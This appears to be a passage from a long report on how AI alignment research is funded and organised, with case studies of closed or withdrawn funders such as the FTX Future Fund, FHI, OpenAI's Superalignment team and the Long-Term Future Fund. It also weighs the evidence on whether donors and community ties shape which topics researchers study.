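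The same theorem might come from a salaried professor at no cost to alignment donors, an independent researcher paid $60,000 a year, or a visitor to MAISI. Its full cost includes the author's time and earlier years of training, no matter who paid for them. A grant covers as much of this as the funder was willing to pay. Even $10 million is small compared with the $160 million that Coefficient gave to Resolution.

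### Which would suffer more from losing support?

A theorist who loses a grant can keep working in the evenings, as Dai may have done, but an experimenter who loses access to computing may have to stop the same day. Theoretical results also last longer. The theorems in *Logical Induction* will still be true in 2036, when few people will want to know how a model from 2026 behaved. Theorists also need less money, so more donors could replace a lost grant. Thousands of people could afford to pay one theorist for a year, but hardly anyone could replace a grant the size of Resolution's.

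However, theorists have very few employers. The organisations that McAleese classed as theoretical research or agent foundations had 12 staff in total in 2025. If a group of four closed, a third of those jobs would disappear, whereas four experimenters are less than 1% of the technical staff he counted. The experimenters could probably also find work at AI companies, which pay well for people who can train and test models. A mathematician who loses a job in agent foundations can also find a good one, but probably on another subject. A single funding decision also matters more to people with few alternatives, as when the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its recommendation for a grant to the theorist John Wentworth.

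The number of potential readers also matters. Suppose each person who understands a subject has a 5% chance of reading a particular proof closely. With 20 such people, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If a forum closes and half of them leave, the chance falls to 40%. With 200 such people, it would stay above 99% even if half left. Experimental work has a number of potential readers closer to the larger figure, because anyone who trains language models can judge much of it.

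Lean software can replace some readers by checking whether a proof is correct, but it can't check whether the proof's definition of corrigibility describes anything a company would want to build. Harms has studied corrigibility for years and thinks nobody understands it well, himself included. He read every application alone, then asked an AI model for a second opinion on 93 of them. The model agreed with him in 73% of cases, but he had judged about 75% of the applications unpromising, so rejecting everything would have matched his views slightly better. For now, the model isn't much of a substitute for a second expert.

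Small fields also tend to stay small, because assessing strangers takes effort. Alex Altair, who runs the agent foundations group Dovetail, told the publication Transformer that vetting unknown applicants was much harder than hiring people he already knew. A theorist has fewer ways to show her ability than an engineer, who can point to working code.

On balance, theory needs less money than experiments but is more fragile. Paying all 12 people in McAleese's count $150,000 a year would cost $1.8 million, less than 0.2% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026, so a donor could protect theorists' jobs cheaply. Replacing the readers of theoretical work would take much longer than funding those jobs, because somebody has to train them and give them a reason to stay.

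Conferences help to create such readers. ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of alignment, first met in 2024, and its organisers planned for more than 100 researchers. That would have been several times the number of theoretical staff McAleese later counted, so many of those invited must have worked elsewhere, including in universities. The conference met at Lighthaven, which is owned by the charity that runs LessWrong, so it still relied on an established alignment institution.

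British public money has made theory somewhat less dependent on American donors. ARIA is funding 15 small projects on mathematics for safe AI, with budgets of up to £500,000 each, or at most £7.5 million in total. But this money has conditions too. Dovetail (2026) used an ARIA grant to offer a ten-week fellowship in graduate-level mathematics, which it had to limit to UK residents and could extend only if it found the funds. Few researchers finish a substantial theory in ten weeks, so the fellowship is better suited to training people than to solving hard problems.

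### Have universities served theory well?

Universities ought to suit theorists better than experimenters. A philosopher or mathematician needs time, a library and good colleagues, and a tenured professor can spend years on an unfashionable question without asking a donor. Someone who works on a whiteboard should also be less drawn to an AI company by its computers.

Universities have served theory best as a source of training, ideas and criticism. Garrabrant, Critch and Tsimerman all studied mathematics at universities, and alignment donors paid for little or none of that education. Gauthier argued for policies over single choices 15 years before Dai's post. Schwarz, whose objections are among the most careful, reviewed functional decision theory as part of an academic's normal unpaid work.

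Universities have been less good at employing people to work on alignment theory. Transformer reports that US federal agencies have limited interest in funding alignment research. A researcher whose work falls between mathematics, philosophy and computer science may also find that no department wants to hire in that area. Some researchers have left secure posts. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician, left the University of Melbourne in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, a safety organisation, according to MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*.

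The Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, and Principles of Intelligence, the charity that sponsors the Alignment Journal, have advertised new two-year postdoctoral jobs on the mathematics of interpretability. *PrincInt PIBBSS opportunities* describes them alongside a summer fellowship in London that pays $4,000 a month plus help with housing. Two years is long enough for serious theory, but the postdoctoral jobs are conditional on funding, according to the Fields Institute's *Centre for Mathematical AI* page, so a university-style post doesn't guarantee an academic's usual security.

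MAISI will borrow its methods from a university mathematics department, including seminars, working groups and guest lectures. But when it needs to publish quickly, it will skip peer review and use lecture notes or blogs, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. Tsimerman says his institute isn't interested in credit and would be "thrilled to be scooped". That attitude carries little career risk for a Fields Medallist, but a younger mathematician who spends a semester there and returns with only blog posts may find it harder to justify the time to a hiring committee.

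Funding a semester's visit could still be worthwhile for the field, because professors who keep their university posts would need only temporary support. Those who remained interested could teach the subject to their students and continue the research even if MAISI closed after two years. MAISI's effect will therefore depend largely on what the visitors do after they go home.

### Theorem-proving AI

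Theorists may soon need access to AI companies' models as well. In May 2026 OpenAI claimed that one of its models had made an important discovery in geometry. Tsimerman, who had tried to solve the same problem, called it "a really impressive piece of work", according to Hemmadi. If AI systems can test conjectures and find proofs quickly, theorists without a good system will be at a growing disadvantage.

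Using an AI model to write proofs requires less access than most experiments do. A researcher can request a proof through ordinary paid queries, without the model's weights or training records. She doesn't have to trust the company, because she can check the proof herself or in Lean. An open-weight model would often be good enough.

The risk is greater if companies keep their best models for mathematics to themselves or charge more than a small grant can cover. A theorist with $60,000 a year can't spend $40,000 of it on computing, while one employed by the company may pay nothing. Companies could also choose which mathematicians get early access, and might favour those whose work they find useful. MAISI's plan to work with OpenAI and other AI laboratories may help its visitors, but theorists elsewhere would need a similar arrangement or a larger budget.

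Easier proofs would also make judgement scarcer by comparison. If an AI system could prove 100 theorems a week about different definitions of corrigibility, someone would still have to decide which definition, if any, captures what people want from a machine. Defining the market criterion was as much of an achievement in *Logical Induction* as proving that an algorithm could satisfy it, and Schwarz's dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares was not about errors in proofs. AI systems may eventually learn to make such judgements well. Until then, theorists will need more computing than they do now, and at least as many people with whom to debate these judgements.

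## What happened when funders and institutions closed or withdrew?

Six funders and institutions that supported alignment research closed, withdrew or changed direction between 2022 and 2026. The best-known researchers generally found new places to work within months, but people who relied on small grants had fewer alternatives. After the FTX Future Fund collapsed, some charities faced demands to repay money they had already spent.

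Each loss is a rough natural experiment, and its aftermath gives some evidence about *r*, the share of lost work that a substitute rescues. For each loss, the useful questions are what the field lost, who was affected, what replaced it and how soon, and which research stopped or moved.

### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried financed the Future Fund with wealth from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he founded. The fund launched in February 2022 and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune (2022).

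In June the FTX Future Fund published a breakdown of its first 262 grants and investments, worth about $132 million. AI projects received 15% of the money:

| How the fund found the project | All awards | AI awards | Money for AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regranting | 168 | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call for applications | 69 | 15 | $5 million |
| Its own staff | 25 | 1 | about $4 million |
| Total | 262 | 76 | $20 million |

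(The staff's AI figures are what remains after subtracting the other two rows, so they are approximate.)

Nearly four-fifths of the AI awards came through regranting. The fund gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and usually approved the grants they chose within 72 hours. Its staff thought they would never have heard of most of these projects otherwise. Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for AI safety research, and more than 20 students got $3,000 to $20,000 for a summer of research or study, mostly on AI safety. Through its open call, the fund also granted $1.5 million for theoretical work by Lionel Levine's group in Cornell's mathematics department.

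If the fund had kept awarding $160 million every six months and giving the same share to AI, AI projects would have received about $48 million a year. The Long-Term Future Fund, then the best-known source of small grants, gave $5 million to $6 million a year.

FTX failed in November 2022, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The fund's team resigned the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned in their resignation statement that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised.

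The loss also affected applicants to other funders. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Open Philanthropy announced that it would pause most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and community-building for about a month, though it honoured existing ones. It expected to fund a smaller share of proposals afterwards, because more projects would be asking for its money and its own assets had fallen in value.

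Suppose two donors split the 200 best projects evenly, and each funds 50 of the top 100. Then one donor disappears. If the other now funds the top 100, it takes on 50 of the first donor's projects and drops 50 of its own. The field loses 100 projects, half of which the first donor had never funded.

One reader argued that Open Philanthropy should spend more for a year or so, rather than only choosing grants more strictly. Another added that the researchers, ideas and vetting were all still there, so each extra dollar should achieve more than usual. He suggested asking the former Future Fund team which grants they were most enthusiastic about, which would have been an easy way to use work already done. However, the fund had been experimenting, and some of its grants were probably not worth rescuing. A third reader preferred three-month exit grants for projects that fell short.

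Open Philanthropy invited the fund's grantees to apply for help. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, it promised to consider the value of continuity but otherwise apply its usual standard, and warned that a sizeable fraction of applications might fail. It aimed to answer most people within six weeks. Open Philanthropy eventually recorded $753,162 for individuals' career transitions, which would have supported about 19 people at $40,000 each. That sum excludes its grants to affected organisations, which it listed separately.

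### Paying back money already spent

A bankrupt company's estate can try to recover payments the company made before it failed, including gifts to charities. A charity whose donor collapses may therefore have to return money it has already received, in addition to losing future funding.

Effective Ventures, which housed the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and several other projects, repaid $26,786,503. According to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*, this equalled the total it had received from FTX in 2022. BERI, a charity that supports university research on existential risk, also returned all its FTX money.

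Lightcone Infrastructure couldn't repay so easily. Its chief executive, Habryka, said it had already spent or committed the money by the time FTX failed. Lightcone ran out of funds in early 2023 and stayed in the red until about the third quarter. Habryka asked Open Philanthropy for money to return to FTX's creditors, but it declined. Lightcone later settled, and Jaan Tallinn helped pay for it, according to a passage from Lightcone quoted by the anonymous forum user CinnasVerses.

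Repayment uses up other donors' money. If a charity receives $1 million, spends $800,000 on research and then has to return the full amount, it must raise $800,000 to replace what it spent, and none of that money can fund new research.

FTX grantees were unsure for two years whether the bankruptcy estate would try to reclaim their grants. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that the deadline for new claims under US bankruptcy law passed in November 2024, except for grantees who had agreed to extend it. A grantee in New Zealand pointed out that the limit there was six years, though he doubted that the estate would pursue a small grant abroad. Another grantee waited for the deadline to pass and then gave the whole amount to charity.

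*How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* reports that FTX and its associates had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations, of which $500 million was an investment in Anthropic. Alignment research lost almost nothing from that investment when FTX collapsed. Anthropic kept the cash, and FTX's estate sold the shares in 2024 for more than $1.3 billion. A student with an unpaid $20,000 grant had no comparable asset to offer a creditor or a new investor.

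The collapse also led Effective Ventures to break itself up. Its projects had shared one legal structure, which made them easier to start but exposed them all to the same claim. It decided to make CEA, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and others independent organisations, which it expected to take one to two years.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute blamed growing administrative difficulties with the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. The faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew its remaining contracts. The university gave a much less specific account, saying it had decided to close the institute after one of its regular reviews of how best to organise research. It said it expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford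 to continue work in the field.

The two accounts are compatible, but only the institute's explains why a group with rich supporters shrank for years. Open Philanthropy had promised the institute about £13 million in 2018, but a university decides whether to fill a post even when a donor pays for it.

The freeze lasted so long that much of the institute's work had moved elsewhere before the institute closed. The Centre for the Governance of AI became independent in 2021. Stuart Armstrong left to co-found the company Aligned AI. Owain Evans founded Truthful AI in Berkeley and was the senior author of the original paper on emergent misalignment. His work is the clearest example of alignment research that outlasted the institute, and it arguably reached more people afterwards.

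Among those who left later, Nick Bostrom set up the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, Toby Ord moved to another Oxford group on AI governance, and Anders Sandberg joined an institute in Stockholm. All three already had international reputations, which made them easy to hire or fund.

The institute's Research Scholars Programme had no close substitute. It paid people at the start of their careers for two years while they decided what to study. MATS has trained many more people, but for a shorter time and on subjects that mentors choose. A scholar who needed a year to realise she had started with the wrong question would struggle there.

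### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, in July 2023. The team aimed within four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured at the time of the announcement.

The promise was for a fixed amount, 20% of OpenAI's computing power in 2023. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, that amount would be only 2.5% of the total three years later. The team apparently didn't get even this. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Unnamed people close to the team told reporters that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and never supplied anything near the promised amount.

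Sutskever left in the same week, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff into other research groups. Leike joined Anthropic later that month to lead similar work. Sutskever co-founded a company, Safe Superintelligence, in June. John Schulman took over OpenAI's alignment research, then left for Anthropic in August. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had resigned from the Future Fund in 2022 and later joined the team, had lost his job at OpenAI in April. He later started an investment firm.

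The team's ideas were easier to transfer to other groups than its computing resources. In its best-known experiment, the team used a model at about the level of GPT-2 to train GPT-4. GPT-4 learned to perform better than the weaker model, which offers some hope that people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. OpenAI published the method and some code, so other groups could continue the work without the original team.

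The team had also started a $10 million grant programme for outsiders, funded by OpenAI and Eric Schmidt. It offered $100,000 to $2 million to academics, non-profits and individuals, and $150,000 fellowships to graduate students. The programme ran for one round. OpenAI made its next gift of similar size to outside alignment research about two years later, when it gave $7.5 million to the UK's Alignment Project.

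The field therefore lost few of the people, and some of the most senior went to Anthropic. But OpenAI lost a group with the standing to argue for computing power and publish its findings. Hiring replacements wouldn't necessarily restore that, because OpenAI had already broken one promise about computing power and could break another.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's theorists

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave up most of its technical research by choice. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and communication first. Its leaders had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that governments needed to halt the development of the most capable systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares then wrote a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025.

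In June 2024 MIRI announced that its agent foundations team, led by Scott Garrabrant, would leave to work independently. The team's members were among the few people in the world employed to study idealised agents.

Some substitutes already existed or appeared soon afterwards. According to Manifund, ILIAD now funds research as well as holding conferences, and people outside universities can apply. Dovetail trains newcomers in agent foundations. Neither offered MIRI's combination of long-term salaries and daily contact with the people who had framed the questions.

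Alignment can lose a line of research even when the researcher stays employed. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a theorist who spent about seven years at MIRI, now works on human genetic engineering. He still contributes to alignment research by evaluating grants for Lightcone Commons, but it is no longer his main research focus. People in such a small field often have other interests they can be paid to pursue, whether for another employer or another cause.

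### Good Ventures in 2024

In June 2024, Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, announced that it would stop funding several small areas, including the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, the possible moral status of AI systems, and much of the community around LessWrong. Moskovitz explained that supporting a cause used up his attention and reputation as well as his money. The foundation continued its main AI safety programme.

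A grantee could do little to change that decision, because Moskovitz hadn't judged its work ineffective. Open Philanthropy's staff could think highly of a project and still be unable to fund it with his money.

Lightcone is the best-documented case in alignment. In December 2024 it had about $200,000 in the bank and expected to need $3 million for the next 12 months, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*. The money would have covered less than one month. Lightcone blamed the shortfall on donors who could no longer give, or expected to give less, for reasons that had little to do with its results.

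Other donors kept both forums open, and Moskovitz supported Lightcone again through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2026. Donors eventually replaced the lost funding, but only after about two years of fundraising by staff who could have been improving the sites. A less well-known organisation with enough money for one month might have closed before anyone changed their mind.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

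The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) specialised in small grants for new projects. According to EA Funds, from 2017 it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of roughly $42,000 each. According to Manifund's figures, the LTFF gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, in 100 to 200 grants. In 2025 it made 20 grants worth $1.2 million.

The fund announced its closure in August 2026, but applicants had felt most of the loss more than a year earlier, when its payments fell by nearly four-fifths. A fund that still accepts proposals can also do more harm than one that has closed, if applicants wait for its answer instead of looking elsewhere.

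Money probably wasn't the main problem. When the managers decided to leave, the fund still held about $3.7 million, three times what it had given in 2025. Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* sets out the reasons of Caleb Parikh, who led it:

- Other funders now made many small grants, which had been rare in 2017.
- He and his colleagues had other work that they thought would achieve more.
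- Full-time grantmakers spend too little time doing research or building organisations to develop a deep understanding of either.
- Grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics created legal work and risks for CEA, which housed the fund.

Parikh admitted that he had begun to let CEA's constraints influence which projects he would consider. He may therefore have ruled out some unusual projects before anyone judged their merits. FTX's collapse may have contributed to this caution, since Effective Ventures, then CEA's parent, hired more lawyers and checked donors more carefully afterward. Parikh doesn't make that connection.

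He also doubts that a shortage of evaluators' time is the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well, and puts more weight on noticing important ideas that others have overlooked. This is a useful challenge to the case for simply hiring more grantmakers, but the people whose applications waited in 2025 did need someone with time to evaluate them.

The managers planned to spend up to three-quarters of the remaining money, about $2.8 million, on existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million would help start the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched to continue much of the same work.

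Many of the same people are involved in both successors. Oliver Habryka, who helped manage the old fund, runs Lightcone Commons and evaluates grants there. Parikh also evaluates grants for Lightcone Commons and advises the Transformative AI Fund. That fund's head, Lowe Lundin, is another Lightcone Commons evaluator. Lightcone waived its 5% fee on the old fund's money, about $100,000 on a contribution of $2 million, to avoid a conflict of interest. One reader replied, rightly, that the larger conflict was the temptation to fund friends and former colleagues, and the waiver does nothing to reduce that temptation.

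Parikh wanted the new fund to have a new name because the old fund's record reflected the judgement of its managers. Lundin works on the new fund full-time and expects most grants to be below $150,000. The fund had published no grants by 1 November, but the database it shares with other EA Funds programmes listed none from any of them for that quarter. The fund aimed to answer applicants within six to eight weeks but warned of longer delays.

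The closure also affected people who give small amounts. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that its fund had relied on two others, LTFF and Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, both of which were closing. Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements to assess, but only one was ready, and it works on nuclear weapons. Much of the money donors gave from October 2026 will therefore wait until assessments finish in early 2027.

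### Who makes small grants to individuals now?

By late 2026, several funders were doing the work that LTFF once dominated:

| Funder | Grants to individuals and new projects | Position in early November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BlueDot Impact | Up to $200,000 | Open |
| SFF's speculation grantors | About 40 people with $400,000 to $500,000 each to give | Open |
| Lightcone Commons | No fixed size | Open |
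| Transformative AI Fund | Usually below $150,000 | Open, with slow replies |
| Falcon Fund, on Manifund's platform | Mostly $25,000 to $150,000 | Open; aims to decide in about a week |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No published sizes | Open; first response within 21 days |
| Halcyon Futures, which helps to start organisations | Up to $500,000 for a career change | By email |
| grantmaking.ai | About $30,000 on average | Closed, with no second round announced |

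The funding available is larger than the funding that disappeared. SFF's speculation grantors have about $20 million to give, up from $4 million when the scheme began. BlueDot gave away more than $9 million in 2026, while LTFF gave $5 million to $6 million in a good year. The speculation grantors and BlueDot also support work outside alignment, as LTFF did.

The new grants suit different people. BlueDot's average grant of about $7,200 could pay for a month or two of work, while funders have paid about $60,000 to $65,000 for a year of independent theory. Larger grants are available, but several are for people changing career or starting an organisation. A theorist who wants to spend a second or third year working alone on the same problem fits neither description very well, and may have to persuade an evaluator at Lightcone Commons or SFF to fund the work.

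Applicants also have to find the right funder. LTFF was a single, well-known place to send an idea. Now an applicant might fill out five forms, although shared applications reduce some of the work. But a delay at one fund no longer holds up nearly everyone.

### How much the cases can show

| Loss | Who felt it most | What replaced it, and how soon | Research that stopped or moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
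| FTX Future Fund, 2022 | Small grantees, and applicants to other funders | Partial emergency help within months; comparable regranting budgets took years | Unknown for most small projects |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2024 | Early-career scholars | New groups, some from 2021 | Alignment experiments moved to Berkeley |
| Superalignment team, 2024 | OpenAI's remaining alignment staff | Senior jobs elsewhere within weeks or months | Much of the work moved to Anthropic |
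| MIRI's theory team, 2024 | Agent foundations researchers | Partial substitutes; no equivalent employer | Some independent work continued; at least one theorist changed subject |
| Good Ventures' withdrawal, 2024 | LessWrong's operator, and small causes outside alignment | Other donors, then Moskovitz again in 2026 | The forums stayed open |
| LTFF, 2025–26 | Independent researchers and small donors | Several funds, mostly during 2026 | Unknown for most applicants |

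Four of the losses came within about six months in 2024. A theorist who stopped publishing that autumn might have lost a job, a grant, or confidence in the approach. Comparing totals from before and after the losses could not distinguish between these reasons.

The field's growth also hides losses. McAleese's estimates of technical staff doubled from 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, which is growth of 26% a year. If growth would have been 30% a year without any of these events, the field would have had 300 × 1.3³ = 659 people in 2025, about 59 more than estimated.

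Growth also makes lost funders and institutions look easier to replace than they would be in a downturn. Leike left OpenAI when other AI companies were hiring fast, and LTFF closed as new donors arrived. The FTX collapse is a better guide to what happens in a crisis, because technology shares had fallen and Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining donor, had less to spend. It became more selective just when more people needed its help.

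A researcher could still get better evidence on the small grants by tracing the recipients of the Future Fund's 76 AI awards and comparing those who received all their money before November 2022 with those who didn't. The fund published lists of its grants, so the recipients can be traced. The timing of a payment probably depended partly on paperwork, which makes this comparison fairer than one between successful and rejected applicants. It would still miss students who would have asked a regrantor for $20,000 in 2023 but took another job without writing a proposal.

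## Do funders and a close-knit community shape what is studied?

Funders and social ties probably shape what alignment researchers study, but the evidence is weaker than critics or defenders tend to suggest. In biomedicine, established scientists rarely change topic for money unless the sum is large. Alignment has few established scientists and many newcomers, so whoever pays for a newcomer's first year has more influence over what they study.

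### Three explanations for a popular topic

When a topic takes off soon after a donor starts to fund it, the donor may have caused the growth or may have noticed what researchers already liked. A new AI system may also have drawn in both researchers and donors. ChatGPT's release, for example, immediately gave researchers a new system to test and also worried donors.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
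| --- | --- |
| Funders caused it | Researchers who can get the money switch topic more often than those who can't, and many leave when it ends |
| Funders followed researchers | Papers and proposals on the topic appear before the donor shows any interest |
| Both responded to new AI systems | Researchers switch at about the same time everywhere, including those the donor doesn't fund |

The order of events alone can't show whether funders shape what is studied. Donors often announce their priorities before they pay anyone, so researchers may switch topics before the money arrives. A perceptive donor may also fund a topic a year before it would have become popular anyway.

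A comparison group helps separate a funder's influence from other causes. Suppose 10% of researchers in each of two countries study a topic, and a donor then funds it in only one of them. Two years later, the share is 40% in that country and 30% in the other. Shared causes such as new AI systems would explain 20 percentage points of the rise in the funded country, and the donor would explain the other 10. The donor's influence could be larger, because researchers in the second country may copy the funded papers. No such comparison appears to exist for alignment research.

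*From Paperclips to Bombs*, the closest available study, examined 884 LessWrong posts from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Software sorted them into posts about abstract risks, such as a superintelligence with the wrong goals, and posts about tangible ones, such as criminals using a chatbot to write malware. On the simplest measure, the tangible share rose from 28.5% to 39.5%. It also rose on stricter measures that allowed for posts mixing the two, and there was a smaller rise after the release of GPT-4.

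This would be expected if new systems direct attention. But FTX collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT appeared, and the study has no data on funding, so it can't separate their effects. It also measured the topics of forum posts, and a post about malware isn't alignment research.

### A genealogy of AI safety

A dataset published in 2026 is an attempt to trace how the whole field developed. It covers 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as grants, papers and the founding of organisations. These events involve 129 actors, mostly organisations, and 18 research directions. Each entry has a date, a source and a confidence rating. To measure researchers' attention to a topic, the compiler counted the arXiv papers each year that contained phrases associated with it.

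The compiler concluded that money and attention rarely arrive together. Which came first seems to depend on the topic:

| Topic | Grants in the dataset | Research | Apparent order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | $1.04 million | 69 papers in 2021, 657 in 2025 | Research first |
| Evaluations of dangerous abilities | None before 2024, then about $97 million | Specialist groups from 2022 | Research first |
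| AI control | $9.4 million to Redwood in 2021, and more later | A formal research agenda by 2023 | Money first |
| Governance | $0.4 million in 2018, $18.4 million in 2023 | Fewer papers than the money would predict | Money first |
| Learning from human feedback | None | 25 papers in 2021, 1,777 in 2025 | No grants to compare |

Learning from human feedback means training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Alignment researchers helped develop the method, and companies then made it a standard late step in training commercial models. Its growth shows that a research topic can spread quickly without philanthropic grants if it improves a product.

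The funding figures are too incomplete to support much, although the table, taken at face value, rules out a single explanation for the whole field. The dataset lists only 79 grants, while the Long-Term Future Fund alone made more than 820. Open Philanthropy's listed grants total $177 million for the entire period, about half of what the organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, says it committed in 2025.

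The entries for evaluations and control also look unreliable. ARC Evals, which became METR, was testing models in 2022, so it must have had funding before 2024. About $66 million of the later money is the entire budgets of government bodies in Canada, Australia and the European Union, which do more than evaluate models. The dataset counts Redwood's early grants as money for control, the subject Redwood is now known for, but in 2022 it also published influential work on interpretability, so some of that money belongs in a different row.

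The FTX Future Fund had awarded $160 million to all its causes by September 2022. The compiler mistakes this figure for the amount the fund pledged at its launch and contrasts it with the $18.7 million the fund paid out for AI safety. A second person checking the entries might well have caught this error.

The compiler acknowledges other limits. The number of events depends on how thoroughly each year was searched, and recent years were searched most thoroughly. Keyword counts also include unrelated papers, and removing the word "interpretability" from one search cut its results severalfold. The compiler also describes the explanations for why topics rose and fell as interpretation. The dataset is therefore useful as a list of dated events to investigate, but it can't show the direction of influence.

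### Interpretability

Interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, is a good test case because its modern form has a clear beginning and prominent critics. In March 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published the first of their "Circuits" articles, which traced how small groups of artificial neurons in an image-recognition model detect features such as curves. Olah then co-founded Anthropic, where a team extended the approach to language models in 2021. Researchers call this approach mechanistic interpretability because they use it to look for the mechanism behind a model's answer.

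Companies therefore paid for the founding work in mechanistic interpretability. Moskovitz and his foundation had put money into both companies, but not specifically for interpretability. Newcomers took up the subject early. A Transformer reader who supported teams at AI Safety Camp remembered interest in it surging there in 2021.

The genealogy puts interpretability's attention about 37 times ahead of its money. The calculation is

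(papers on the topic / grants for the topic) ÷ (papers in the field / grants in the field) ≈ 37.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a grant. The dataset leaves out company payrolls and counts investments separately, so interpretability may have been short of grants but not necessarily of money. Another $37 million or so would bring it close to the field's average. At $500,000 a year each, 25 company researchers would cost that much in three years, and Goodfire alone raised $50 million from investors.

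Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest "misguided". According to Transformer, he attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". The influence of Anthropic's leadership is plausible, because the company published striking results and offered well-paid jobs, which gave ambitious students good reason to learn its researchers' methods.

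The evidence about grantmakers is more mixed. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with experts from 2023 and early 2024, found that mechanistic interpretability was among the directions that most excited them. But it also quotes Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy and thought that tests of models' outward behaviour deserved more of the effort relative to interpretability. One employee's opinion doesn't show what her employer funded, but it counts against the idea that grantmakers all favoured the same topic.

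Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, offered a less conspiratorial account in a 2024 paper that Transformer quotes: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Students choose a subject that has mentors, academics agree to supervise what students ask for, and donors then receive more good applications on it. Because each group follows the others, the topic can keep growing even if no donor planned it.

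In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's internal activity into features that people can label, did worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful requests. The team gave the tool lower priority. Late that year, the publication Transformer reported that the company was pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work.

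Experimental results, rather than a donor's withdrawal, seem to have prompted at least the first of these changes, which is how science should work. A company can also move a whole team to a new topic with one decision. A student who has spent two years learning the same tool has more to lose by changing direction, and may look for a funder who is still interested in it.

On this evidence, company researchers started interpretability research, and donors and training programmes probably helped it to spread. Donors' records could show how much their funding helped. If most applicants whose interpretability proposals were rejected studied it anyway, the money had little effect on their choice of topic.

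### The First Monday study

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, began researching how the AI safety community spreads its ideas. She told Hendrix (2024), in the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had often met the community's members as a student at Berkeley. She expected Sam Bankman-Fried's money to make an already close-knit group much more influential. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, lists her collaborators as Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang. The study appeared in the journal *First Monday* in 2024.

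Ahmed and her colleagues treat AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. Theirs is a qualitative study, which describes and interprets the community's practices rather than measuring their effects. They examined four channels through which it develops and spreads its ideas:

- online community-building, including forums and career advice;
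- forecasts of AI progress;
- research papers;
- prize competitions.

They use an imaginary computer science student to illustrate how these channels can work together. She joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and follows debates on the forums. She then takes a job building language models because she wants to reduce the risks, and reads safety papers on the same forums in her spare time. One community supplies her reading, her career plan and her idea of good research, though nobody forces her to accept them.

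Prizes can reach people who would never join a close-knit research community. In 2022, for example, the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of AI's dangers and timing. The prize rewarded disagreement, but the fund chose the questions and judged the answers.

Grants can also lead professors to take up a donor's question without adopting the donor's beliefs. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors used FTX money to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching and thought of it as just another grant. Whether such grants spread an ideology or bring in independent experts depends on how free the professors are to reach conclusions the donor dislikes.

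The study gives a convincing account of how someone could absorb a set of priorities. But it has no comparison group, so it can't show what the student would have studied without the forums. Its publication was also somewhat insular. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the special issue in which it appeared, told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed one another's work and that many of the papers had struggled to get published elsewhere. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, said that earlier reviewers had discouraged them from writing about power. That may be true, and alignment researchers make a similar complaint about academic journals.

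### The charge of insularity

The worry is that the same small group of people funds alignment research, does it, judges it and hires based on it. Many of them share offices, and some are friends, housemates or partners. If they share a mistaken assumption, the people best placed to notice it have reasons not to look for it, and outsiders who notice it may be ignored.

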